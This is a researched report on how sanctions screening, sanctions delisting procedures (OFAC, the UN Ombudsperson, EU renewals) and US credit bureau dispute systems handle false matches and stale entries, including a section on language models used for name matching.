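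100 × (1 − edits ÷ length of the longer name, counting the space)

| Name in the customer file | Edits | Similarity to "Munir Awad" |
|---|---|---|
| Mounir Aouad | 3 | 75 |
| Muneer Awad | 2 | 82 |
| Munir Ahmad | 2 | 82 |
| Munir Awad | 0 | 100 |

A French-speaking clerk might spell the same Arabic name "Mounir Aouad", yet that spelling scores lower than Munir Ahmad, a different name. With a threshold of 80, the bank gets an alert about Mr Ahmad but not about Mr Aouad. Lowering the threshold to 75 flags both men, but also a great many other people. Even with a score of 100, the customer may be a different person with the same name as the one on the list.

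Suppose a bank has a million customers, five of whom are on a sanctions list. With a loose threshold, the software flags all five, but it also flags one in 200 of the other customers, or about 5,000 people, so only about one alert in a thousand is correct. With a tighter threshold, it flags one in 2,000 of the others, or about 500 people, but it misses two of the five listed people, who keep using their accounts. More than 99% of the alerts are still false matches.

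No threshold can separate customers who share a common name. If 200 customers are called Munir Awad, all 200 score 100. Checking the year of birth would rule out most of them. If their births were spread evenly over 50 years, about four would have been born in 1966. A passport number would show whether any of them was the listed person, but the bank can compare only the details in the list entry. List keepers do revise their entries. The UN (2026) announced amendments to 21 entries on the ISIL and Al-Qaida list on a single day in August, and a November 2025 notice of OFAC action included new identifying details for one listed person.

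Banks set their thresholds low because the law punishes them for misses. OFAC can fine a company that did not know it was dealing with a listed person. In the UK, the Treasury's sanctions office fined the Bank of Scotland £160,000 in November 2025 after its software failed to connect two spellings of a Russian name, according to AML Analytics' *Fuzzy Matching in AML Screening* (2026). AML Analytics sells tests of screening systems, so it benefits when banks worry about fines, but the fines do give banks a reason to keep thresholds low. A false alert takes up some staff time at the bank, while the customer has to wait for the money or go without the loan.

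### TransUnion v. Ramirez

In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez went with his wife and father-in-law to buy a car from a dealer in Dublin, California. The dealer ordered a credit report from TransUnion, one of the three big American credit bureaus. The report contained the warning "INPUT NAME MATCHES NAME ON THE OFAC DATABASE", and the salesman refused to sell Ramirez the car, as JD Supra recounts. His wife bought it instead. Ramirez was embarrassed in front of his family and cancelled a planned holiday, according to Class Defense Blog's *Supreme Court Adopts Robust View of Article III Standing Limitations in TransUnion* (2021).

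According to Cane's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, TransUnion had offered these alerts to lenders as an add-on since 2002. The software compared only a consumer's first and last names with those on OFAC's list, according to a summary of the ruling by the law firm Severson. Credit files normally contain a date of birth, as do many OFAC entries, so TransUnion could easily have checked that too. It also had warning of the problem from a 2010 case, in which a federal appeals court ruled against it because Sandra Cortez's credit report had linked her to a listed woman with a similar name who was a generation younger.

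Ramirez sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to ensure reports are accurate. His class action covered 8,185 people with OFAC alerts in their files. Both sides agreed before trial that TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to potential lenders or other businesses during the seven months the case covered. Nobody outside TransUnion received the alerts on the other 6,332 in that period. A jury awarded the whole class more than $60 million, and an appeals court cut the sum to about $40 million.

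In June 2021 the Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to four. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion decided the case on standing, the rule that a federal court can hear only people who have suffered a concrete injury. The 1,853 had standing because TransUnion had told a third party that they might be terrorists or drug traffickers, an injury much like defamation. The 6,332 lacked standing because TransUnion had not sent out their alerts, and Kavanaugh compared them to someone insulted in a letter that the writer keeps in a desk drawer. The risk that TransUnion might send the alerts later could not support a claim for damages, though a serious and imminent risk might support a request for an injunction. The Court also rejected every claim about the confusing format of TransUnion's letters to consumers except Ramirez's, as Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides TransUnion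 LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) explains.

Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by the Court's three liberals, dissented. He argued that Congress had given each consumer a personal right to an accurate file, and that violating that right was enough of an injury to sue. He added that TransUnion had sent out nearly a quarter of the class's alerts in seven months, which suggests that the rest were not safe from disclosure.

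The majority had a point about evidence, since none of the other class members showed that they had suffered as Ramirez did. But whether someone could claim damages depended on whether a lender had happened to request their report, not on how careful TransUnion had been. Under this rule, a company that finds thousands of false matches in its files owes most of those people nothing in federal court until it discloses the matches to someone else, so it has less financial reason to look for them. The remaining remedy is the credit bureau's ordinary dispute process, which starts only when the consumer complains.

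OFAC's entries may have been accurate throughout. TransUnion used OFAC's list of suspected criminals to add thousands of new designations to the files of people who were not on it.

### What language models can and cannot fix

Allen and Hatfield tested whether large language models could tell names apart better than the older software. They took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists, all from ten countries in Europe, North America and Oceania. They paired each with an identical copy, an unrelated name or address, a close variant that should match and a close variant that should not, which made 2,756 pairs. For example, "Havin Bank Ltd" should match Havin Bank Limited, but "Haven Banking Co." should not. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the close variants. Eight models from other developers and several fuzzy-matching methods scored each pair from 0 to 100.

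Across thresholds from 80 to 95, the four larger models produced on average 92% fewer false matches than the best fuzzy method and found 11% more of the true ones. The four smaller models produced 80% fewer false matches and found just as many true ones. The main reason was that the fuzzy methods gave fairly high scores to both kinds of close variant, whereas most of the models' scores were near 0 or near 100, so the bank's choice of threshold made little difference.

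The language models were also much slower. The larger ones took about three minutes to make 400 comparisons, which fuzzy matching finished in seven thousandths of a second. Allen and Hatfield therefore tried a cascade. Identical names counted as matches, fuzzy matching settled pairs that scored below 45 or above 98, and only the pairs in between went to a language model. This cut the time by 45% without a loss of accuracy.

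The results do not apply directly to a case like Ramirez's. Allen and Hatfield excluded the names of individuals because OFAC's lists contain so many phonetic spellings of them, and they compared pairs rather than searching a whole list. Half of their pairs were true matches, compared with five in a million customers at the imaginary bank. Even if the 92% reduction held at that bank, 5,000 false alerts would become 400, and only about one alert in 80 would be correct.

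*Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts* (2026) comes closer to the problem of people's names. It tested open language models, which a bank can run on its own computers, on alerts about customers with variant Turkish spellings. Without any filter, 135.5 innocent customers per 1,000 would have gone on to a senior analyst. The best model reduced that to 0.6 while wrongly clearing 1.5% of the listed people whom the fuzzy search had flagged. A strict rule on dates of birth did far worse, sending up 24.4 innocent customers per 1,000 and clearing 49.1% of the listed people. A more forgiving rule sent up the same number of innocent customers but cleared only 1.8% of the listed people, about as few as the best model. At least in this test set, which was built to be difficult, dates of birth are useful for raising doubt but dangerous to treat as conclusive.

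Models can also prevent mistakes earlier, when a data company decides whether entries on two lists describe the same person. If the company wrongly merges two people, one person's record acquires the other's sanctions, and every client receives the merged record. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) describes a trial in which one model classifies whether the entries match, a second checks for reasons to doubt the result, and a human decides if the models disagree.

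All of this deals with false matches. The models cannot determine whether a listed man financed terrorism, or whether he stopped ten years ago. A perfect matcher would find and freeze every one of his accounts, enforcing a wrong or outdated entry more thoroughly than the old software did. Correcting the entry is up to whoever put it there.

### Asking OFAC

Petitioners usually seek removal from OFAC's list by writing to OFAC. They can argue that the basis for the listing was insufficient, that circumstances have changed, or that they will remove the reason for it, for example by leaving a company's board. OFAC may send questionnaires and may agree to a meeting. It then decides the petition itself and is not bound by a deadline.

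OFAC's guidance for petitioners gives four examples of grounds for removal. Three describe stale entries: the person has changed their behaviour, has died, or no longer fits the basis for the designation. The fourth is mistaken identity. OFAC also says in the guidance that it removes hundreds of names each year. That total doesn't show how often petitions succeed, because it includes people removed without petitioning, for instance when the government ended a whole sanctions programme.

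Getting off OFAC's list may not end all the restrictions, because the Commerce Department has separate lists of people and companies subject to export restrictions. Global Sanctions' *US De-listing* explains that a request to leave the department's Entity List goes to a different committee. People can also sue OFAC, but American judges review its decisions deferentially, asking whether the agency had enough in its file to justify the listing rather than whether the accusation is true.

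### Thirteen years of Yassin Kadi

Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, spent years dealing with all three systems. OFAC listed him in October 2001 on suspicion of financing Al-Qaida. The UN followed within days, and the EU then copied the UN entry into its own law and froze his European assets. He denied the accusation throughout.

Kadi sued the EU in December 2001. In 2005 a lower EU court dismissed the case, holding that it had almost no power to review a measure that implemented a Security Council decision. The European Court of Justice disagreed in September 2008, holding that EU law had to respect fundamental rights even when it implemented such a decision. It found that the EU had frozen Kadi's property without telling him the evidence against him or giving him a real chance to answer it. The court annulled his listing but left it in force for up to three months so the EU could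 repair the procedure.

The European Commission obtained a summary of the UN's reasons, sent it to Kadi, received his comments and relisted him in November 2008, just before the deadline. He sued again. In September 2010 the lower court annulled the second listing, calling the process a formality, and asked whether a freeze that had lasted almost ten years could still count as temporary. The Commission, the Council and the UK appealed, and his assets stayed frozen during the appeals.

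The UN removed Kadi from its sanctions list in October 2012, and the EU then did the same. The appeal over his EU listing continued until July 2013, when the EU's highest court confirmed the annulment. It held that the EU needed at least one adequately supported reason for a listing, and that nobody had produced evidence to support the allegations against Kadi. In the United States, a federal judge had upheld OFAC's listing in March 2012, finding that the agency's file gave it sufficient grounds. OFAC removed him in November 2014.

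Kadi spent eleven years on the UN list and thirteen on OFAC's. The court rulings do not show whether his entry was wrong at the start. European judges looked for proof and found none, while the American judge applied a less demanding test and found it met. Kadi won twice in Luxembourg, but neither win got his money back. His removal from the UN list came through an office created after he first sued.

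### The Ombudsperson, and the other UN lists

The Security Council created the office of the Ombudsperson for the ISIL and Al-Qaida list in December 2009, fifteen months after Europe's highest court first ruled in Kadi's favour. One of its purposes is to keep such cases out of court, the Ombudsperson said in a briefing (UN, 2023). The office is independent of the governments that propose names. It requests evidence from them, does its own research, interviews the petitioner and sends the committee a full report with a recommendation.

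The Ombudsperson asks whether there is a reasonable and credible basis for the listing today. A petitioner can therefore succeed because the entry was wrong from the start or because it has gone stale, and the published outcome does not show which. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, it takes effect after 60 days unless all 15 committee members agree to keep the person listed or one of them refers the case to the full Security Council. This reverses the usual UN practice, under which a single government can block a removal.

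In the latest full count, *Lettre datée du 28 mars 2025, adressée à la Présidente*, the then Ombudsperson, Malanjum (2025), reports that the office had accepted 112 petitions by 28 March 2025. The committee had decided 105 of them after the full procedure, granting 72 (69%) and refusing 33. The total can be split using an earlier count by the UN (2021).

| Petitions decided | Granted | Refused | Share granted |
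|---|---|---|---|
| 84 by early 2021 | 62 | 22 | 74% |
| 21 from then to March 2025 | 10 | 11 | 48% |

The fall might mean that the clearest mistakes of the early 2000s have already been corrected, since the people with the best cases had good reason to apply first. Some of the fall could also be chance, because there are only 21 recent decisions.

Recent cases took just over a year. The office sent the petition of Lionel Dumont, a Frenchman, to the committee in December 2023. He came off the list on 21 February 2025, 60 days after the committee heard the report on him. The final stage was shorter for the two people refused in the same half-year, because the committee decided on the day it heard their reports.

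That is a small number of petitions in 15 years for a procedure with those odds. Malanjum (2024), in *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson addressed to the President*, attributed this to a lack of awareness among the people on the list. No new petition had arrived in the previous six months. Governments were also slow to help, and seven did not reply to requests for information in the two cases completed in that period. For the third report running, he asked the committee to consider updating its published reasons for listing someone when it refuses that person's petition, because otherwise the person may keep facing allegations that the Ombudsperson's investigation has superseded.

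The office was also fragile. In the 2025 report, Malanjum wrote that a UN cash shortage forced him to cancel an interview with a petitioner and delayed the case by two months. He worked on a consultant's contract that depended on short-term budgets, and had given notice that he would resign in October. The Council has extended the office's mandate until June 2027, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*.

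People on the UN's other lists have had to use a much weaker procedure, the Focal Point for De-listing. It passed requests to the governments concerned without investigating them or making its own recommendations. By 5 March 2024, it had received 124 requests and finished processing 116 (UN, 2024). But governments could repeatedly ask for more time. The UN's *2023 informal report of the Focal Point for De-listing* mentions a request from 2014 that was still open at the end of 2023 for that reason.

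In July 2024 the Security Council voted unanimously to strengthen the Focal Point and asked the Secretary-General to appoint someone within three months to run it (UN, 2024). The new office is supposed to deal directly with petitioners and gather information. The new procedure applies only once the appointment has been made, according to the UN's *Procedures for delisting*.

### Renewal in the EU

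The EU's own lists work differently, because they expire. The Council, which represents the member governments, has to renew its Russia listings every six months and most others once a year. If it does nothing, the names drop off. This is an expiry rule of the kind that the Los Angeles police apply to stolen cars, and it ought to protect people who would never think of complaining. (Kadi did not benefit, since EU listings copied from the UN's ISIL and Al-Qaida list have no such date.)

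In practice the Council renews a whole list in one vote. In March 2025 it extended the Russia listings of about 2,400 people and organisations, let four listings lapse and removed three people who had died. Those seven entries were 0.3% of the total. At the rate used for illustration earlier, one entry in ten going out of date each year, roughly 120 would have gone stale in six months. The comparison is harsh, because many Russian officials and businessmen were listed for past actions, which do not go out of date. But press reports attributed the four lapses to pressure from Hungary, which could have vetoed the entire renewal. The deadline gave Hungary's government leverage, and the lapses may have had little to do with anyone rereading the files.

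Court cases show individual renewals more clearly. The EU put the Tamil Tigers, a separatist group in Sri Lanka, on its terrorist list in 2006. The Sri Lankan army destroyed the group as a fighting force in May 2009, but the Council of the EU kept renewing the entry. In 2017 the EU's highest court upheld the annulment of renewals made between 2011 and 2015. It ruled that after so much time and a military defeat, the Council could not rely only on old national decisions and needed more recent evidence that the danger persisted. By then, later renewals with revised reasons had replaced the annulled ones, so the group stayed on the list. It lost a further challenge in 2021.

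In April 2024 the EU's General Court ruled that the Council had not proved its case for listing the Russian bankers Mikhail Fridman and Petr Aven in February 2022 or for keeping them listed until March 2023. They remained under sanctions because the judgment did not cover later renewals. A case takes about two years and a listing lasts six months, so the Council has usually renewed a listing several times by the time the court rules on it.

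Sometimes the Council changes the listing criteria instead. In September 2013 the General Court annulled the listing of Iran's state shipping line. The Council had shown that the company carried arms in breach of a UN embargo, but the sanctions targeted support for nuclear proliferation. The Council widened its criteria in October and relisted the company in November. Officials had clearly reviewed the file, but with little openness to a different result. The same court upheld the new listing in 2017.

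The EU removed the People's Mojahedin Organisation of Iran, an exiled opposition group, from its terrorist list in January 2009, after judges had annulled the group's listing three times in little more than two years. On this evidence, an expiry date forces the Council to make a decision but not to check the facts. When the Council did bring newer evidence or reconsider its reasons, it usually did so because a court had told it to, and only a small share of those listed ever sue.

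### The case for caution

List keepers have a good argument against removing names too soon. Someone delisted by mistake can empty an account in an afternoon, and relisting them the next day will not recover the money. The European Court of Justice accepted this argument in 2008, in the same judgment that found Kadi's rights had been violated. It delayed the annulment of his listing because he might otherwise have moved his assets before the EU could relist him, and because the listing might still prove justified. The same reasoning allows governments to freeze assets first and explain afterwards.

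Sanctions are also meant to be reversible. OFAC tells petitioners that the aim is to change behaviour, not to punish, and the threat works only if people who comply can expect relief. The Sanctions Monitoring Board's *ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Regime* records that in November 2025 the Security Council passed a special resolution removing Syria's interior minister and its new president, who had been in power for less than a year, from the ISIL and Al-Qaida list. Delegates wanted to clear the way for Syria's economic recovery, so the stale entries had become a problem for governments as well as for the two men. Few others on the list can count on governments having such a reason to remove them.

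The danger of early removal also varies by entry. It is serious for a financier with accounts in several countries, slight for someone with no known assets, and gone once the person has died and the estate is settled. The harm to other people does not shrink in the same way. Munir al Qubaysi's entry lasted from April 2004 to December 2025, and the UN's notice of its removal gives no reason. For those 21 years, the entry gave banks a reason to stop anyone called Munir Awad, whatever effect it had on al Qubaysi himself.

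## Credit files and the automated dispute system

The false terrorist alert that kept Sergio Ramirez from buying a car was an add-on to TransUnion's main product, the credit report. TransUnion and its two large rivals, Equifax and Experian, each keep a file on most adults in the United States, listing their loans, credit cards, missed payments and bankruptcies. Lenders, landlords, insurers and some employers buy reports drawn from these files, and Americans cannot opt out.

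On paper, people with credit files have far better protection than people on terrorist watchlists or sanctions lists. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, they can read their own files and dispute any entry for free. The credit bureau then normally has 30 days to verify the entry or delete it, and most negative entries expire after seven years. Equifax alone handles about 765,000 disputes a month, according to *Consent Order* (2025), its settlement with the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The check is weak because the bureau usually asks the company that supplied the entry whether it is right, and accepts the answer.

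### How entries reach a file

Credit bureaus get most of their information from banks, card companies and debt collectors, which the industry calls *furnishers*. Furnishers send updates on each account, including the balance and payment record, and the bureau's software then matches the account to a person's file.

If the software assigns an account to the wrong file, it creates a "mixed file", in which one person's debts appear in another person's report. *Automated Injustice Redux* (Wu, Best and Mancini, 2019), a report for the National Consumer Law Center, attributes mixed files to a loose rule that lets the bureaus match an account to a file when only seven of the nine digits of the Social Security number agree. The bureaus were still matching accounts this way in June 2026, according to the Center's *What States Can Do to Stop Credit Reporting Abuses*.

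For any nine-digit number, 2,997 others match it in at least seven digits (81 differ in one digit and 2,916 in two). If Social Security numbers were random, about 620 of the 208 million Americans with credit files would have one of those 2,997. Checking names and addresses rules out nearly all of these people, but it can fail to separate a father and son with the same name. Social Security numbers are also not fully random. Until 2011 the government issued them by region and roughly in sequence, so relatives who applied together could get nearly identical ones.

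The loose rule allows for clerical errors. A clerk who swaps two neighbouring digits changes two places, and a bureau that required all nine to match would leave that borrower's debt out of the file. Wu and colleagues argue that the bureaus tend to include too much because their paying customers, the lenders, would rather see a false debt than miss a real one. Banks make a similar choice when they set a low threshold for sanctions alerts.

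A debt in a mixed file is a false match, since the entry may be accurate about whoever ran up the debt. Furnishers also make entry errors, such as recording an on-time payment as late, and leave stale entries when they fail to report that someone has paid. In *Homeowner sues Mr. Cooper, credit bureaus over botched mortgage reporting*, Romero (2026) describes a lawsuit that alleges a stale entry. The homeowner had completed a court-supervised repayment plan and paid her mortgage in full. She claims that her loan company (Mr. Cooper) and all three bureaus kept reporting the loan as bad despite several disputes.

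A furnisher can wrongly mark a living borrower as deceased, and a lender who sees the mark is unlikely to approve a loan. The National Consumer Law Center points out that this happens even to people whose credit cards show regular activity and payments, a contradiction that simple software could catch. Banks and government agencies also check the Social Security Administration's death records. The agency said in 2025 that it receives about three million death reports a year and corrects less than a third of one per cent of them, which could still mean up to 10,000 living people a year. In April 2025, according to press reports, the government deliberately entered more than 6,000 living immigrants in the death records, hoping that losing their bank accounts and jobs would make them leave the country.

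### One dispute, step by step

In January 2025 the CFPB sued Experian over its handling of disputes. The CFPB's *First Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Redress, Disgorgement, and Civil Money Penalties* (2025) describes Experian's dispute procedure in unusual detail. There is little doubt about how the procedure basically works, although Experian denies the allegations and Equifax did not admit the similar findings in its own settlement.

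Suppose a woman owes a card company $5,000, and the company agrees to take $3,000 and forgive the rest. She pays, but her Experian file still shows $2,000 overdue. When she disputes the entry on Experian's website, she has to pick a reason from a list that has no option for a settled debt. The instructions tell people who have settled to choose "Account paid in full", so she does.

Experian's software converts her choice into a three-digit code, 106, which means "Disputes present/previous Account Status, History". Experian's own staff use a more accurate code, 010, "Settlement or partial payments accepted", for disputes that arrive by phone or post, but the website does not. The code goes onto a one-page electronic form with her name, address, date of birth and Social Security number, and the account as it currently appears. Sometimes the form includes a line or so of explanation. Her settlement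 letter should also be attached, though the CFPB alleges that Experian's staff sometimes leave such documents out.

The form goes to the card company through e-OSCAR, a web platform owned by the three big bureaus and a smaller one. An employee or a program at the card company compares the form with the company's records. If the settlement never reached its accounts system, the records still show $2,000 overdue and match the form. Wu and colleagues write that many furnishers did nothing beyond this comparison, even though their own records had probably caused the mistake.

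The card company returns the form, using a two-digit code to tell the bureau to keep, change or delete the entry. The bureau follows the instruction and sends the woman a letter. Perhaps nobody at either company has read the agreement that would have decided the matter.

Asking the lender is sensible because it holds the original account, and a bureau has no other way of knowing whether a payment arrived in March. If a bureau accepted every borrower's word, its files would soon contain few bad debts. But the lender is also the most likely source of the error, and the reviewers at the terrorist screening centre had the same difficulty when they reread the file that had led to the listing. An independent check needs other evidence, and the CFPB found that Equifax often had such evidence and did not use it. Its staff did not review most of the documents that people submitted online. Under rules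 it did not publish, it excluded credible documents for small defects such as a partial account number. In bankruptcy disputes it relied on a contractor's automated search and did not check the federal courts' online records, which are inexpensive and easy to consult.

The CFPB alleges that Experian accepted obviously impossible replies from lenders, such as an overdue amount larger than the whole debt, or a borrower who first fell behind a month after paying the balance down to zero. It also alleges that in some cases Experian's software altered the reply until it looked consistent, without asking the lender which figure was wrong.

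Several courts have held that a credit bureau is not liable for leaving a disputed entry in place if the dispute depends on a legal question, or if nobody can check the mistake objectively. There is a fair argument for this, since a clerk at a credit bureau is in no position to decide whether a contract is valid. The National Consumer Law Center argues that courts have applied this reasoning much too broadly. It cites a Florida case in which a thief had pleaded guilty to identity theft and fraud, but the bureau and the lender still refused to remove the resulting debt from the victim's report. The court found neither of them responsible.

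### How many files contain errors

The best measurement of credit report accuracy is more than a decade old. It comes from a study that Congress ordered from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), another consumer regulator, which published the main results in February 2013. The FTC recruited 1,001 people who matched the general public in demographics and credit scores. A researcher helped them check their 2,968 reports for possible mistakes. Participants then used the ordinary procedure to dispute any that might affect their credit standing. FICO, the company behind the most widely used credit score, rescored the reports so that the researchers could measure how much the errors affected the scores.

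| Result | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Found a possible error that might affect their score | 26% |
| Had at least one report changed after a dispute | 21% |
| Saw their score change as a result | Slightly over 10% |
| Had an error serious enough to make borrowing more expensive | 5% |
| Saw a score change by more than 100 points | 0.4% |

The 26% and 21% figures come from Claims Journal's *Five Percent of Consumers Had Credit Report Errors* (2013); the FTC's own summary rounds them to one in four and one in five. Wu and colleagues apply the results to all 208 million people with files and estimate that 42 million have errors and 10 million have serious ones. Because the sample was about 1,000, the number with serious errors could plausibly be from 7.5 million to 13 million.

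The study counted a participant as having a confirmed error if a bureau changed the report, whether or not the entry was wrong. Bureaus delete entries that a lender fails to verify in time, including accurate ones, so the 21% may be too high. It could also be too low, because a real error would be missed if a lender wrongly confirmed the debt, and participants had no reason to dispute mistakes in their favour. The study cannot establish which effect is larger.

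The industry welcomed the study in a press release, PR Newswire's *FTC Report Confirms Credit Reports Are Accurate*, which also cited a CFPB finding that only 1.3% to 3.9% of consumers dispute anything in their reports. But a low dispute rate is poor evidence of accuracy when a quarter of people find possible errors once someone helps them look. Even if 3.9% of people disputed an entry, and every one of them had a real error and won, they would make up less than a fifth of the 21%.

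In 2015 the FTC reported on 121 participants whose disputes had not been resolved to their satisfaction. Thirty-seven of them had come to accept that the bureau's information was right. The other 84 still believed that at least part of it was wrong, though nobody established which of them were right. Half of the 84 planned to give up, so a bureau should not treat the end of a dispute as a sign that the consumer agrees.

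Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, has since asked volunteers to check their own credit reports. In 2021, 34% of nearly 6,000 volunteers found at least one error. In 2024, 44% did, and 27% found one that the organisation considered serious. The National Consumer Law Center calls these percentages similar to the FTC's, but that overstates the similarity. People who suspect a problem are more likely to volunteer, and many of the errors were wrong addresses or misspelt names that do not affect a score. The volunteers also reported what they believed to be mistakes, without the disputes and rescoring that the FTC used, so their results should be compared with the FTC's 26%, not its 21% or 5%. The surveys cannot show whether reports have become less accurate since 2013.

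### Half a minute per item

In 2021, TransUnion had 171 employees responding to disputes over 38 million separate entries, according to ProPublica (2026), an investigative news organisation. That is about 222,000 entries per employee, or one every 32 seconds if each worked 250 eight-hour days.

No one works like that, because software handles many of the entries from start to finish. If it handled 90% of them, each employee would have about five and a half minutes for each of the rest. That is enough time to read a letter and choose a code, but probably not to call a lender and ask why its answer contradicts the letter. TransUnion told ProPublica that it had since hired more people but would not say how many.

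The bureaus have little commercial reason to spend more on investigations, because the person who benefits from an investigation is not a customer and cannot move to another bureau.

### Rebecca Sheppard's four attempts

Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, found a $240,000 student loan on her credit reports that belonged to her former husband. This false match lowered her score by about 85 points and threatened her plan to move with her disabled father into a home that suited him better.

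She disputed the debt twice with the bureaus. In June 2025 she complained through the CFPB, which forwards complaints to companies and requires a reply. All three bureaus answered that they had verified the debt as hers, without addressing the documents she had sent. In December she tried again by certified mail and enclosed a letter from the loan's account manager confirming that she was not responsible for it. TransUnion replied by postcard that it did not believe she had sent the letter.

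Sheppard sued all three in January 2026. TransUnion settled soon after ProPublica published her story in March. The case against Equifax and Experian was still pending that spring, when ProPublica (2026) reported that both had denied her allegations in court.

Her case is easy by the standards of credit disputes, because the source of the entry had already said in writing that it was wrong. An automated system designed around asking the source still did not register the correction.

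### What changed after 2024

ProPublica used Sheppard's case to illustrate a wider drop in how often Experian and TransUnion gave consumers "relief" on complaints sent through the CFPB. Bureaus report whether they gave relief when they close a complaint, and it usually means they changed something in the file. Relief had become about ten times as common under the Biden administration as in 2020, after the CFPB criticised the bureaus for shoddy investigations. In February 2025 Russell Vought, the CFPB's acting director under the Trump administration, ordered the agency to stop nearly all its work. ProPublica found that Experian gave relief on nearly 20% of complaints in 2024 and less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate was steady until the summer of 2025 and had roughly halved by October.

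Equifax showed no similar decline. Days before the change of government, it had signed the consent order, paid a $15 million penalty and accepted five years of obligations on how it handles disputes. The order may explain why Equifax kept correcting files when the other two companies cut back, but a comparison of three companies can't establish that.

The comparison is suggestive, but it involves only three companies, and some details do not support it well. The order deals with disputes that people send to Equifax directly and does not specifically mention complaints that arrive through the CFPB. Equifax also had about a year to make many of the changes, so they may not explain its results in 2025. Sheppard had no success with Equifax either. Experian, whose rate fell furthest, was the only one of the three that the CFPB was suing over its disputes that year. According to the CFPB's account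 of the case, *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*, a judge twice dismissed claims as too old but let the agency rewrite its complaint, and refused to dismiss the third version in October 2025. The parties were still gathering evidence in 2026. The lawsuit, which might end in a penalty years later, evidently did not have the same effect on Experian as whatever was happening at Equifax had there.

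The measure is also unreliable because the bureaus had been using different definitions of relief, as the CFPB announced in June 2026. The CFPB also reported that the number of complaints the three bureaus closed with relief rose from 1.3 million in 2024 to 2.1 million in 2025. Since Experian granted almost no relief in 2025, nearly all of the 2.1 million must have come from Equifax and TransUnion. TransUnion may therefore have granted relief on more complaints than before, but on a smaller share of the complaints it received.

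The bureaus attribute the lower rates to a surge in baseless complaints, which could explain a fall the size of TransUnion's. If the number of complaints doubled and every additional one was baseless, a rate of 20% would drop to 10%. Bringing it below 1% would take more than a twentyfold increase. *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (Berry, 2026) reports that the CFPB's total for all companies and products only about doubled, from 3.2 million to 6.6 million. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) also found that the number of Experian complaints ending in relief had fallen, not just the percentage. Meanwhile, Experian made more use of "administrative" responses, which a company can give when, for example, it believes an unauthorised third party sent the complaint.

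So Experian either changed how it treated complaints or changed how it labelled them. It did not answer ProPublica's questions about the drop. Four Democratic senators then asked all three bureaus for their data by 14 May 2026, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Duckworth, Kim, Blunt Rochester Press Credit Reporting Companies on Abandoning Consumers* (2026). Relief rates cannot show whether weaker enforcement left more errors in people's files. Finding out would require checking random samples of complaints from before and after enforcement weakened against bank and court records.

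### Complaints by the million

The CFPB received about 150,000 complaints about credit reporting in 2019 and more than five million in 2025. These figures count complaints, not people, although the National Consumer Law Center writes of "5 million people". Someone who names all three bureaus in one online session creates three complaints, so five million complaints could come from about 1.7 million sessions, and from even fewer people if some filed more than once.

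The CFPB attributes much of the growth to credit-repair firms, which charge people to challenge negative entries, and to influencers who encourage their followers to complain. New AI tools can also write and send complaints for people. Experian told ProPublica that some of the firms mislead customers into thinking accurate information can be removed. Each baseless complaint takes up time that an investigator could have spent on a case like Sheppard's.

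The bureaus try to filter out complaints in which a third party has hidden its involvement. ProPublica reports that both the CFPB and a House subcommittee found the filters too broad and said they rejected legitimate complaints. Sheppard's postcard looks like an example. Her persistence may also have counted against her, because Equifax's policy was to presume that a third dispute about the same entry within 90 days was frivolous unless it contained new information. Credit-repair firms do send the same dispute repeatedly, but so do people whose first two disputes failed because nobody read the attachments.

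The bureaus contribute to the volume in other ways, and they differ in how often their records confirm that a person has complained before. In the 18 months to June 2025, about 90% of the people who complained to the CFPB about a bureau said they had already tried to resolve the problem with it. The CFPB found that Experian confirmed an earlier dispute about as often as its complainants claimed one, while Equifax confirmed it in about 37% of cases and TransUnion in around 30%. The gap between the companies suggests that much of the discrepancy comes from record-keeping, though many people who complained about Equifax and TransUnion may have been lying or confused. Only Equifax recorded any cases in which a furnisher had made an error in the first investigation. This data shows no way for the other two to notice if one lender is wrong far more often than the rest.

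During 2026 the CFPB responded mainly by making complaints harder to file. Since 4 February, people have had to click through warnings that they should first dispute an entry with the credit bureau. The National Consumer Law Center (2026) says the industry had requested this change. In June the agency added identity checks by email and mobile phone, and said it was exploring ways to deal with users who appear to abuse the system. The center's *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three* objected that the agency had not explained how it would tell abuse from a genuine complaint. The identity checks seem reasonable for someone who wants a company to change a financial record. The warnings are harder to defend, since the CFPB had said that the credit bureaus cannot reliably tell who has already disputed an entry.

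In August the CFPB also stopped publishing complaints in consumers' own words. It called them "a less-than-representative sample of one-sided experiences", in a statement quoted in ProPublica's *Dispatches* (2026). That description is accurate, and nobody should estimate error rates from these complaints, but reporters and investigators used them to find patterns worth checking.

People whose disputes fail can still sue. Consumer protection suits in federal courts reached a ten-year high in 2025, partly because of credit reporting, according to Law360's *FCRA, TCPA Drive Consumer Protection Suits To 10-Year High*. Settlements can exceed the penalties regulators impose. Equifax's $15 million penalty covered both its dispute failures and a coding error that had sent lenders wrong credit scores. Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit* reports that in August 2026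 the company agreed to pay $100 million to settle a class action over a three-week scoring error in 2022. But those consumers' scores had been sent to lenders, and *TransUnion v. Ramirez* usually requires such disclosure for damages.

### Delete it if nobody answers

American credit law requires a bureau to delete a disputed entry if it cannot verify it in time, whereas an entry on a terrorist watchlist stays if nobody acts. The bureau must pass the dispute to the furnisher within five business days and finish its investigation within 30 days, or 45 if the consumer sends more information during that period. This puts the burden of proof on the company that wants to keep the entry. The rule is particularly useful for disputing old debts, because a collector who bought an account years after the loan may have no paperwork to verify it.

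The same default gives people a reason to dispute debts they owe. If a lender misses the deadline in one dispute out of 50, someone who challenges the same accurate entry ten times has an 18% chance of getting it deleted. A rule against frivolous repeat disputes therefore has a legitimate purpose, though it needs an exception for people whose evidence the bureau never examined.

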